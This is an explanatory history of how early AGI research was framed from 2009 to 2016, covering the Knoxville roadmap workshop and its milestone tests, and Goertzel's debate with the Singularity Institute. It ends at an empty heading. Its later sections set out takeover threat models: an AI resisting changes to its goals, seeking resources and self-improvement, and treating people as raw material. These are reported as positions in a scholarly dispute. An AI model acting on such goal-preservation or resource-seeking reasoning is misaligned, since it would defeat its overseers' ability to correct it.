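# Near-Term Applied AI and Long-Term Superintelligence: How Early AGI Research Was Framed, 2009–2016

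## What "AGI" meant around 2010 and who worked on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Around 2010, few professional researchers would admit to working on one. Most of the field built narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or domain, such as a chess program or a search engine. A few small groups wanted to return to the field's older, broader aim of building a general machine. Between 2009 and 2016, work on AGI moved from workshops that the organisers paid for themselves to laboratories with rich backers, including DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. AGI researchers disagreed with the mainstream, and with one another, about what to build first, when a general machine would arrive, and whether it could end human life.

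### How AI became narrow

The general aim is as old as the field. John McCarthy and his colleagues planned the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, from which histories usually date AI, around the simulation of human intelligence. As jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts, their topics included reasoning, language and machines that improve themselves. As late as 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, expected machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

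The General Problem Solver, one of the best-known early programs, illustrates where the confidence came from and why it faded. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and letter sums such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for an unknown digit. But it learned nothing, and Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that the problems it solved were never really general.

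According to American Heritage, by the 1970s nobody could get a computer to understand a children's story as well as a four-year-old does, so researchers turned to narrower problems. Some worked only on vision, some only on robots that could move about, and others on expert systems, programs that reason with specialist knowledge in a field such as medical diagnosis. This work produced a few industrial products in the 1980s and a larger number of failures. Statistical methods, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, began to work in the same decade, but each system could still do only the job it was trained for. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

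Some projects continued to pursue general intelligence. From the mid-1980s, the staff of Cyc entered common-sense knowledge into a computer in formal logic, hoping that a large enough store of it would support a general mind. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to put all the pieces of intelligence together at once, and failed. Goertzel and Pennachin thought it failed because the engineers had no theory of how the mind works, and that most of their colleagues had wrongly concluded that integrated general systems were a bad idea. They wrote that by the mid-2000s AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as though its advocates were proposing a perpetual motion machine.

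Apart from AGI's bad reputation, researchers disagreed about whether solving narrow problems would add up to a mind. Much narrow work assumed it would, treating a good vision system and a good planner as steps towards one. Goertzel and Pennachin accepted this "to a certain extent", but objected that the best way to build one aspect of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole system, so the finished parts may not fit together. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that "AGI" was "a pejorative" that made everyone outside the general project look frivolous, and that narrow goals such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. Neither side could prove its case in 2007, and Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that none of the approaches in their own book had been "terribly successful yet".

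### Where the word came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, to little notice, in a paper by Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argues that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make a military balance between equal powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not need to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

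Shane Legg, a New Zealand AI researcher, came up with the term again a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had turned to AI, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and needed a title. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence, so he asked friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

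Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because its opposite, "weak AI", would insult people whose systems were beating grandmasters. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the thesis, attacked by John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel had reservations about "AGI" too. He admitted that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

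The book came out in 2007. In its preface, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely define AGI as AI with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control and "the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", including problems unknown to it when it was built. They were describing a kind of mind, whereas Gubrud's definition depended on whether a machine could replace a person at work. A system with no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition.

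A community slowly formed around the term. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said he began by looking for money and collaborators for his own project. Bruce Klein, a futurist interested chiefly in human immortality, tried and failed to raise the money, and decided that the subject first needed a better reputation among investors. The two held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, with Klein covering most of the cost. Goertzel came away convinced that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, which they hid because of "the reputation risk". The first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. Goertzel kept it open to any technical approach, so participants had to share only the goal.

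The term "AGI" was still fringe in the late 2000s. Goertzel (2007), who had reason to be generous, guessed that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference would want to talk about human-level general intelligence, and he called that progress. Legg himself used a different but hardly more cautious phrase for the title of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

### What Legg means by it now

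Legg is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. In September 2026 he, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they define AGI as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In March, Burnell and colleagues had proposed a way to measure this. They list ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten can match nearly everyone. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) takes the median as the minimum for AGI.

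Legg also uses a sliding scale, which is easy to confuse with the institute's definition. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. His forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 is for minimal AGI, but "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain" sounds more like full AGI. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that forecast and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Anyone comparing a 2010 forecast with the present also has to ask first which kind of AGI the forecaster meant.

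### Superintelligence and its dangers

Legg's scale ends in superintelligence, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described as a machine that would "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Goertzel disliked the phrase "human-level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low.

An intelligence explosion, or hard takeoff, is a rapid rise from human-level to far superhuman ability, driven by machines improving machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. If people build a machine as good at designing AI as they are, it can design a slightly better one, which can design a better one still, and so on. Gubrud's paper mentions the same "explosion of intelligence" and suggests that matching a human engineer might already amount to surpassing one, because a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without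 the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person. Whether the process explodes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If the remaining improvements get harder faster than the designers get better, progress slows down instead.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation could recover.

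The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI whose goals are shown in advance to be compatible with human values. LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* explains that an Unfriendly AI might have values so alien that it saw no worth in most of what people do, without hating anybody. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in 2013, described the research problem as how to ensure that "the first self-improving intelligent machines" will be human-friendly and stay that way. That wording assumes that the machines will improve themselves, and Goertzel complained to him that it left out people who worried about AI for other reasons.

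### The three groups

Nearly everyone in the field was an applied researcher. They worked in universities and companies on useful systems for particular tasks, and they thought talk of AGI was premature or unhelpful. Some sceptics went further and doubted that the term meant anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but for the same reason they plan badly. This argument counts against the idea of a perfectly general mind, which Goertzel had already given up. It has less force against a machine that merely matches the human mixture of strengths and weaknesses. It is hard to know how many applied researchers really held such views. Goertzel found the academics at his 2006 workshop much more interested in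 superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work, but people who accept an invitation to an AGI workshop are not a representative sample.

The AGI builders set out to make general intelligence and expected to learn about its safety on the way. Goertzel was the most visible of them, and in 2009 he helped convene a group to draw up a roadmap. The builders agreed on little technically. In the 2007 book, Pei Wang builds on an unusual logic of uncertainty, Hugo de Garis wants to evolve neural circuits and assemble them into a brain, and Marcus Hutter gives a mathematical account of an ideal agent. Legg was also one of the builders, and when he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, he put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of the business plan, according to Kahn.

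Risk-first researchers held that safety must be solved before anyone builds AGI. They reasoned that a machine able to improve itself might leave people no second chance to get its goals right. Their two main institutions were the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. They had close social ties to the builders. Yudkowsky attended the Bethesda workshop, and his long chapter in the 2007 book included a section on "recursive self-enhancement". Goertzel was still an adviser to Yudkowsky's institute in 2013, though he doubted much of what it said.

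### Three questions inside "near-term versus long-term"

A group's framing of AGI consists of its answers to three questions: what to build, when AGI will come, and what is at stake. Its answer to one is a poor guide to its answers to the others. People often divide these groups into applied researchers working on the near term and everyone else working on the long term, but this division mixes the three questions together.

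Goertzel used both short-term and long-term language about AGI, which shows how ambiguous these labels are. In the preface to the 2007 book, he and Pennachin say that AGI work is distinguished by its focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". In his talk published the same year, he calls general intelligence "the most interesting thing in the long run". The two statements are compatible, because the first is about when to start building and the second is about what matters most in the end.

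Builders often expected AGI sooner than applied researchers did. Goertzel and Pennachin had heard serious estimates ranging from five or ten years to centuries, all from scientists who already believed AGI was possible. Those who expected AGI early were not necessarily alarmed, and many builders thought the danger was modest or could be handled along the way. The very detailed table of contents of the 2007 book has no heading on safety or risk. Headings are weak evidence of what the contributors privately feared, but they do show what this group thought a book on AGI had to cover. Legg was an exception, a builder who took the danger very seriously and went ahead anyway.

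Gubrud fits neither camp. He thought advanced AI might arrive as early as the first few decades of the century and could help bring on a world war. But he mainly feared that states would race to arm themselves with machines that followed orders. Friendly AI would not have done much to address that fear, because the machines he worried about would already be obedient.

The arrival date of AGI also matters less to the risk-first position than its critics tended to assume, because it matters only relative to how long safety work will take. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years but thinks the safety problem will take sixty has reason to start today, while someone who expects it in ten and thinks the problem will take two can reasonably wait to see what the machines look like. An applied researcher may think AGI is a century away, or will never arrive, and still believe that the narrow systems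 already in use are doing serious harm.

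## The AGI Roadmap Workshop

In October 2009 a group of people trying to build AGI met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work out a shared plan. Itamar Arel, who ran the university's Machine Intelligence Laboratory, had argued for a roadmap earlier that year at AGI-09, part of Goertzel's conference series. Twelve people, including Arel, Goertzel and Sam Adams of IBM, wrote up the discussions, and *AI Magazine* published the article in spring 2012. The magazine belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, so the article reached researchers who mostly avoided the term "AGI".

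### Why Deep Blue and Watson fell short

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) explain general intelligence by contrast with two IBM machines that lacked it. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess unless someone rewrote much of its code. Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011, had a far wider range, but they still considered it narrow. It missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flyer could have answered. More importantly, moving it to insurance work or a call centre would take new programming and people to score the relevant data by hand. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

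The workshop participants took their goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. Nilsson argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay, which is close to Gubrud's definition of AGI. Thousands of narrow programs, one per task, could in principle meet that goal, so Nilsson also called for general-purpose systems with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities" that people could then teach to do any of the thousands of jobs.

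Such a distant goal is little help in judging a prototype, so the group adapted two lists from John Laird and Robert Wray, who worked on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, with components such as memory, reasoning and learning that serve every task. One list gives eight characteristics of a good test, and the other gives twelve requirements for the machine. For example, the test environment has to be open, so that the machine cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. The machine has to hold beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives, such as that there is milk in a closed fridge. It has to "realize a symbol system", meaning roughly that it represents things with symbols it can combine and reason over. It should also handle new tasks without being reprogrammed. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure, but the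 Knoxville group let the system change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as the programmer did not change it.

Laird and Wray had also warned that it may not be possible to extend an architecture that meets some of the requirements to meet the rest without losing the ones it already meets. Goertzel and Pennachin had made much the same complaint about narrow AI. The workshop left this problem to individual teams and concentrated on finding tests.

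### A map of childhood

A technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point, through a series of milestones, to an agreed result. The group had no agreed starting point because every project began from different assumptions. Instead, it mapped a landscape of milestones that teams could reach by any route.

The landscape is human development. One axis carries the four stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget:

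- sensorimotor, from birth to two, when infants learn to perceive, reach and walk
- preoperational, from two to six, when they acquire language and mental images but cannot yet combine them logically
- concrete operational, from six to adolescence, when they master classes, numbers and basic logic
- formal operational, from adolescence, when they can reason about hypothetical events

The other axis shows three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed that children develop through other people. The first along the axis is internalisation, in which speaking aloud gradually becomes silent thought. The second is the zone of proximal development, which is what a child can do with help but not yet alone. The third is the set of tools, such as books and calculators, that a culture hands down. The far corner represents full human-level intelligence.

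The Vygotsky axis is weak because its categories don't form a sequence as Piaget's stages do. A toddler and a physics student both have a zone of proximal development, and both use tools. A milestone's position along that axis therefore means less than the diagram suggests.

The group listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to emotion and motivation, but declined to put them in order because rival approaches disagreed about the order. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually wanted perception and movement first and language later, while those who worked with formal logic wanted the reverse. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, by Gruetzemacher and Paradice, reports that the organisers were still disappointed. Participants found it hard to agree on a direction because each advocated the roadmap that suited their own framework. The organisers had hoped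 for a single route but ended up with many possible ones, and no way to tell at the start which was easiest.

### The seven scenarios

Adams and colleagues announce seven scenarios, each a set of tasks in a specified environment, and then describe six. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which marks the far corner of the map. Four of the others follow a child through school:

- Preschool learning: a robot, or a character in a virtual world, attends a nursery with areas for blocks, ball games and drama, and takes tests that psychologists give to children. In one of them, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to work out where Sam thinks the ball is.
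- Reading comprehension: the machine works through the primary-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the usual assessments. It also has to judge a text, including what its author was trying to do and whether it is fair.
- Story and scene comprehension: the machine reads a story and retells it in another form, such as a film sequence, or watches a film and retells it in words.
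- School learning: a virtual student, visible to the class as an avatar on a big screen, joins a real high school. Hidden staff may do its seeing and hearing for it, as long as the pupils do not know. Its academic progress counts, and so do its classmates' opinions of it and its effect on their learning.

The other two scenarios are the hardest to stage but the easiest to picture. In one, general video-game learning, a machine has to learn a wide range of games, including some its developers had never heard of. It gets the same picture and sound as a human player and acts through the controller, with no access to the game's code or internal state. Nobody tells it the rules, so it has to learn the game by pressing buttons and watching what happens, with the score as reward and punishment. The testers record how well it plays and how long it takes to learn. Adams and colleagues thought that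 even *Pong* might be too hard to start with, and they put *Tomb Raider* and *Half-Life* at the top of the range. They valued games partly because a good move often brings its benefit much later, so the player has to work out which of many earlier actions was responsible. No one had yet shown a scalable way for a machine to do this.

The "Wozniak test" is based on a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Knoxville group turned this into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. The owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to ring or knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste, and serve it in another room.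 It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It should also cope if it has knocked on the wrong door, and it should know that a percolator needs its top to work but a drip pot doesn't.

The separate abilities were already standard research topics in 2009, but combining them was difficult because in an unfamiliar house "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week of practice. They also thought cheating would be very hard, because the only affordable way to build such a robot would be to give it general learning skills, which would let it learn other chores too. They claimed less for the test than the later, popular version described in Scientific American, in which making the coffee is proof of AGI. They compared it to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a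 person in conversation, but only for machines with bodies, and treated it as a special case of Nilsson's test.

### What the plan assumed and left out

The plan was modelled on childhood, so it assumed that a machine would acquire abilities in roughly the human order, even though the group had declined to rank them. It also assumed that researchers would design the architecture of a mind, and that many small teams would progress faster by working on the same tests. Adams and colleagues did not want the roadmap to become a contest, because its organisers would have to decide which tasks came first and so would favour some approaches. They offered a rule of thumb instead. A system that did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering a quarter of the competence areas would be interesting. One that covered half would be very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be almost there.

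They saw that the tests could mislead if a developer wrote a separate narrow program for each task and added a simple switch to choose among them. They proposed using broad families of tasks, many of which involve learning, so that even the specialised programs would have to learn a great deal.

The article does not discuss danger. It comes closest near the end, where Adams and colleagues hope that a roadmap will help the "study of social implications" to proceed in a more structured way. The list of competences includes altruism, empathy and self-control, but as abilities to test for, and the coffee robot must avoid colliding with people and pets. Yet they describe their goal as a system that might exceed human performance across the full range of mental abilities. They knew that people worried about this. One of the twelve, J. Storrs Hall, had written a book on machine ethics in 2007, and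 Goertzel had debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky for years.

### What Goertzel wanted to spend

In October 2010 Goertzel published an estimate of what fast progress would require. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on CogPrime, his design for a general mind, and were building the system in OpenCog, an open-source framework. His plan, which resembled the preschool scenario, was to build an "AGI toddler" first, then teach it and study it.

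He asked for 33 people. Ten would develop the AI, five would make the software run efficiently across many machines, five would build a robot body, five would build a virtual world and five would provide support. He, Pennachin and a business manager would run the project. At about $130,000 each, the staff would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. He guessed that the toddler would take five years and cost $25 million in total, but said it could take three years or eight. Moving to Brazil or China and relying more on local staff would cut the total to about $10 million.

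Goertzel had much less funding, and a good part of it came from customers. His company, Novamente, took on applied AI contracts and improved OpenCog when a job needed it. He estimated that about 40% of the design existed, and said that the choice of which 40% to build had mostly followed what was useful to Novamente's applications. He added that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's function. When the company won fewer contracts that could use OpenCog, it paid for less OpenCog work.

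Almost all of Goertzel's budget was for salaries, and he guessed that a few hundred ordinary four-processor computers would be enough for the toddler. His figures depend on a design that nobody had shown to work, so they are better evidence of what an AGI builder thought he lacked than of what AGI would cost. He had talked to several people who could have afforded the whole budget. They were interested, but he expected that if they asked an AI expert at the local university, the expert would probably tell them human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration startling enough to change their minds, but he could not easily build one without their money.

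### The milestones in late 2026

About a decade after the workshop, Gruetzemacher and Paradice considered progress in video games, reading and primary-school tasks among the most impressive advances since then. They said these areas made up over half of the roadmap, although they thought the amount of true progress was debatable. They also judged the roadmap a much better guide than forecasts had been.

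Machines have since far surpassed the academic milestones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The high-school textbook in the school scenario is far easier. But the school scenario also required that classmates accept the machine and learn more with it in the room, which exam scores do not measure.

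The game milestone has been partly met. DeepMind's programs that learned Atari games from the screen were the early landmark. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a player to copy people using 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, and its skills carried over to games it had not seen. The closest match to the Knoxville rules is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% under a standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only its own written notes. Astra's best score, 99.9%, came under a set-up that also preserved its reasoning between moves. With that set-up and the highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But these games are turn-based, with fixed rules and clear goals.

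Commercial games are harder. In *Game2Player* (2026), a November test in which models played downloadable games in real time, the strongest closed models made about 60% progress. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that frontier models could not play through games like *Pokémon* unless people built special aids. The models known for finishing *Pokémon* used software that read the game's memory directly, which the Knoxville rules forbade.

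Nobody has reported a robot that passes the coffee test, but different robots have managed different parts of it. Robots can make coffee in a prepared place. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes a wheeled robot called Memo that made an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, in late 2025, filling, tamping and locking the filter itself. CHIP's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) reports on a Chinese trial in which six robots ran a shop and made 147 coffees, though two failed the company's own assessment.

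The company Figure also sent its humanoid robot into 30 homes it had never seen, to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, it completed 56% of whole tasks, against 9% for a similar system without Figure's pretraining on human behaviour. This is good evidence for the claim that general learning is what makes unfamiliar houses manageable. The chores did not include making coffee, and the robot failed nearly half of its tasks, which leaves it well short of the ten-year-old.

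Astra can also run a robot. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how it explored a laboratory kitchen, built a digital copy to keep track of where things were, and fetched a person's tablets without being told which drawer they were in. It stood still while processing, and its finger motors overheated. A broader test, *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gave robots open-ended household jobs such as hosting guests or preparing dinner. The best system scored 15.4 out of 100 in simulation, and Astra scored 6.0 in a real home. The planners often identified what to do but then got stuck retrying a single action.

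Grasping seems to be the main obstacle. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models in a simulated humanoid test steered perfectly through a warehouse, but none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine.

Nilsson's employment test is also unmet, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes that he gave no definition or test. It lists Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores are high by the standards of 2009, but many paid jobs require manual work that robots are not yet ready to do.

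The decision not to rank the abilities has held up better than the map, because machines did not follow the human order of development. They acquired the reasoning at the adult end of the map early and still lack the sensorimotor skills at the infant end. Adams and colleagues had listed deep learning among the approaches that would start with perception and movement, but the most advanced deep learning systems learned mainly from language.

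The requirements have also lasted better than the expectation that researchers would design a mind to meet them. When Astra plays an unfamiliar game, it writes itself a compact algebraic shorthand for the objects, rules and plans, according to ARC Prize. This looks much like the symbol system that Laird and Wray asked for, but Astra seems to have learned it without a designer building it in. Teaching by demonstration also continues, though in settings that do not much resemble a nursery. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots.

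Researchers now share tests, as the workshop's participants hoped, but a few very large companies hold the best scores on many of them. One run of Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 under the standard set-up. Goertzel budgeted about $700,000 for a year's hardware and office space, enough for about 27 such runs.

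## Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute was one of OpenCog's first backers, though some of its supporters later told Goertzel that the project could kill everyone. In 2008 the institute and Novamente provided the seed money to build OpenCog from some of Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, and the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel eventually gave up the title.

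By 2010 the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work. Goertzel thought this followed from their belief that building an AGI without a safety proof would probably end the human race. On that view, nobody should build an AGI, or even publish on how to build one, until someone has the proof. He described this history and his disagreement in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an October 2010 blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

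Goertzel had recently posted about his plans for OpenCog, and many of the comments came from people who had picked up the institute's ideas. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct tie to the institute, and he stayed on good terms with its staff. He spoke at the Singularity Summits, the institute's conferences on the future of technology, and praised the organisers for inviting people who disagreed with them.

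### The Scary Idea

The "Scary Idea" was Goertzel's name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety, or something close to one, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI was an existential risk, along with nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI, but he rejected the claim that this outcome was highly likely. He said that Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson all knew the institute's thinking well and did not accept the idea either.

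He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values will probably drift into one with little or no respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
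- A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without proven safety will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He was reconstructing an argument he opposed, but the institute did not disown its conclusion. In 2012 Muehlhauser, who had recently joined the institute and was now running it, published a series of dialogues with AGI researchers. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he granted that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view" at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written one ten years earlier. The closest was a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, based on a talk at the 2009 Summit, which argued only that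 an intelligence explosion was plausible.

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had just written *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) to set out the basics. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one could benefit them enormously. They recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down AI capabilities work. Goertzel agreed with most of it and found it unexciting. He complained that people from the institute said in conversation that an uncontrolled explosion would almost certainly destroy everything people value, then retreated to the much weaker claim that it could when he challenged them.

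### Random minds and stupid goals

Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he was teaching with his father at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random from the space of minds has effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. In his post he had called the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible", but he thought it had no bearing on his project.

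The institute had a better argument available that does not depend on picking minds at random. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defended it by describing how to build an example. Suppose a machine is very good at working out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. If its answers are connected to motors, the result is a very capable agent that wants only paperclips. It never has to consider whether paperclips are worth having. It also will not change its goal later, because it judges every action by the number of paperclips that follow, and giving up on paperclips would mean fewer of them.

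Goertzel did not believe that a real superintelligence would keep a goal such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", according to which intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, whatever is possible in principle. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run largely on implicit processes and its goals would drift. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. He also called the Mickey Mouse goal "out of harmony with the Cosmos", a phrase that Muehlhauser did not understand.

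Goertzel was right that showing something is possible does not show that it is likely. But even if he was also right that a machine's goals would drift, a machine that lost interest in Mickey Mouse would have no obvious reason to become interested in people. His other example was weaker. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel thought this task was too simple to hold a superintelligence's interest, but a reader pointed out that many clever people have spent years on it.

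A strange goal is dangerous only if pursuing it leads the machine to harm people. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves unless their builders explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom generalised this to other things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and keeping one's goals from being changed. Yudkowsky applied the point to people, who are made of atoms that the AI can use for something else. Goertzel accepted that such things would be useful for a wide range of goals, but denied that the AGIs people actually build would therefore pursue them. He thought that would follow only if AIs had evolved or were competing for resources. Muehlhauser answered that it follows from planning alone, since any system that makes plans will notice what helps them succeed. Muehlhauser's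 argument seems stronger, because Goertzel never explained why a good planner would need competition to see the use of more resources.

On the forum Less Wrong, where many of the institute's supporters gathered, a commenter in a 2010 thread about Goertzel's post argued from the economic principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a rich country trades with a poor one. The commenter said that even a machine better than people at everything would gain by trading with them, since it could not do everything at once. Others replied that this argument holds only if the alternative to trading with people is ignoring them, and fails if the machine can turn them into something more productive.

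### Fragile values

Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile, since it has changed over the centuries and exists in many forms, and he expected it to keep evolving alongside AGI. The institute was concerned instead with the difficulty of specifying human values for a machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) surveyed moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to show that what people want is complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky added that happiness, freedom and justice probably do not reduce to one another, so telling a machine to "just make humans happy" would leave most of them out. Human values may well survive centuries of change among humans even if an attempt to specify them for a machine would fail to preserve them.

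Goertzel partly agreed, calling human value "nebulous and fuzzy" and saying that people grasp it mostly through experience. But he concluded that the way to get it into an AGI was to live with the AGI, an approach that nobody can formalise or guarantee.

Pei Wang went further in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so no designer can fix them at the start, and safety has to come mostly from education. He said nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. Muehlhauser replied that a machine's intermediate goals would change but its final goals would not, because a system has a reason to preserve the final goals it already has. Wang did not think a system's initial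 goals kept that kind of control over it.

If Wang is right, the institute was attempting something impossible, which is not very comforting. One reader remarked that people are already terrible at raising children, and that an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make children fairly predictable. On this view, Wang's argument was a good reason not to fund research into safe design, but it did not justify funding the development of AGI.

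### How fast a takeoff could go

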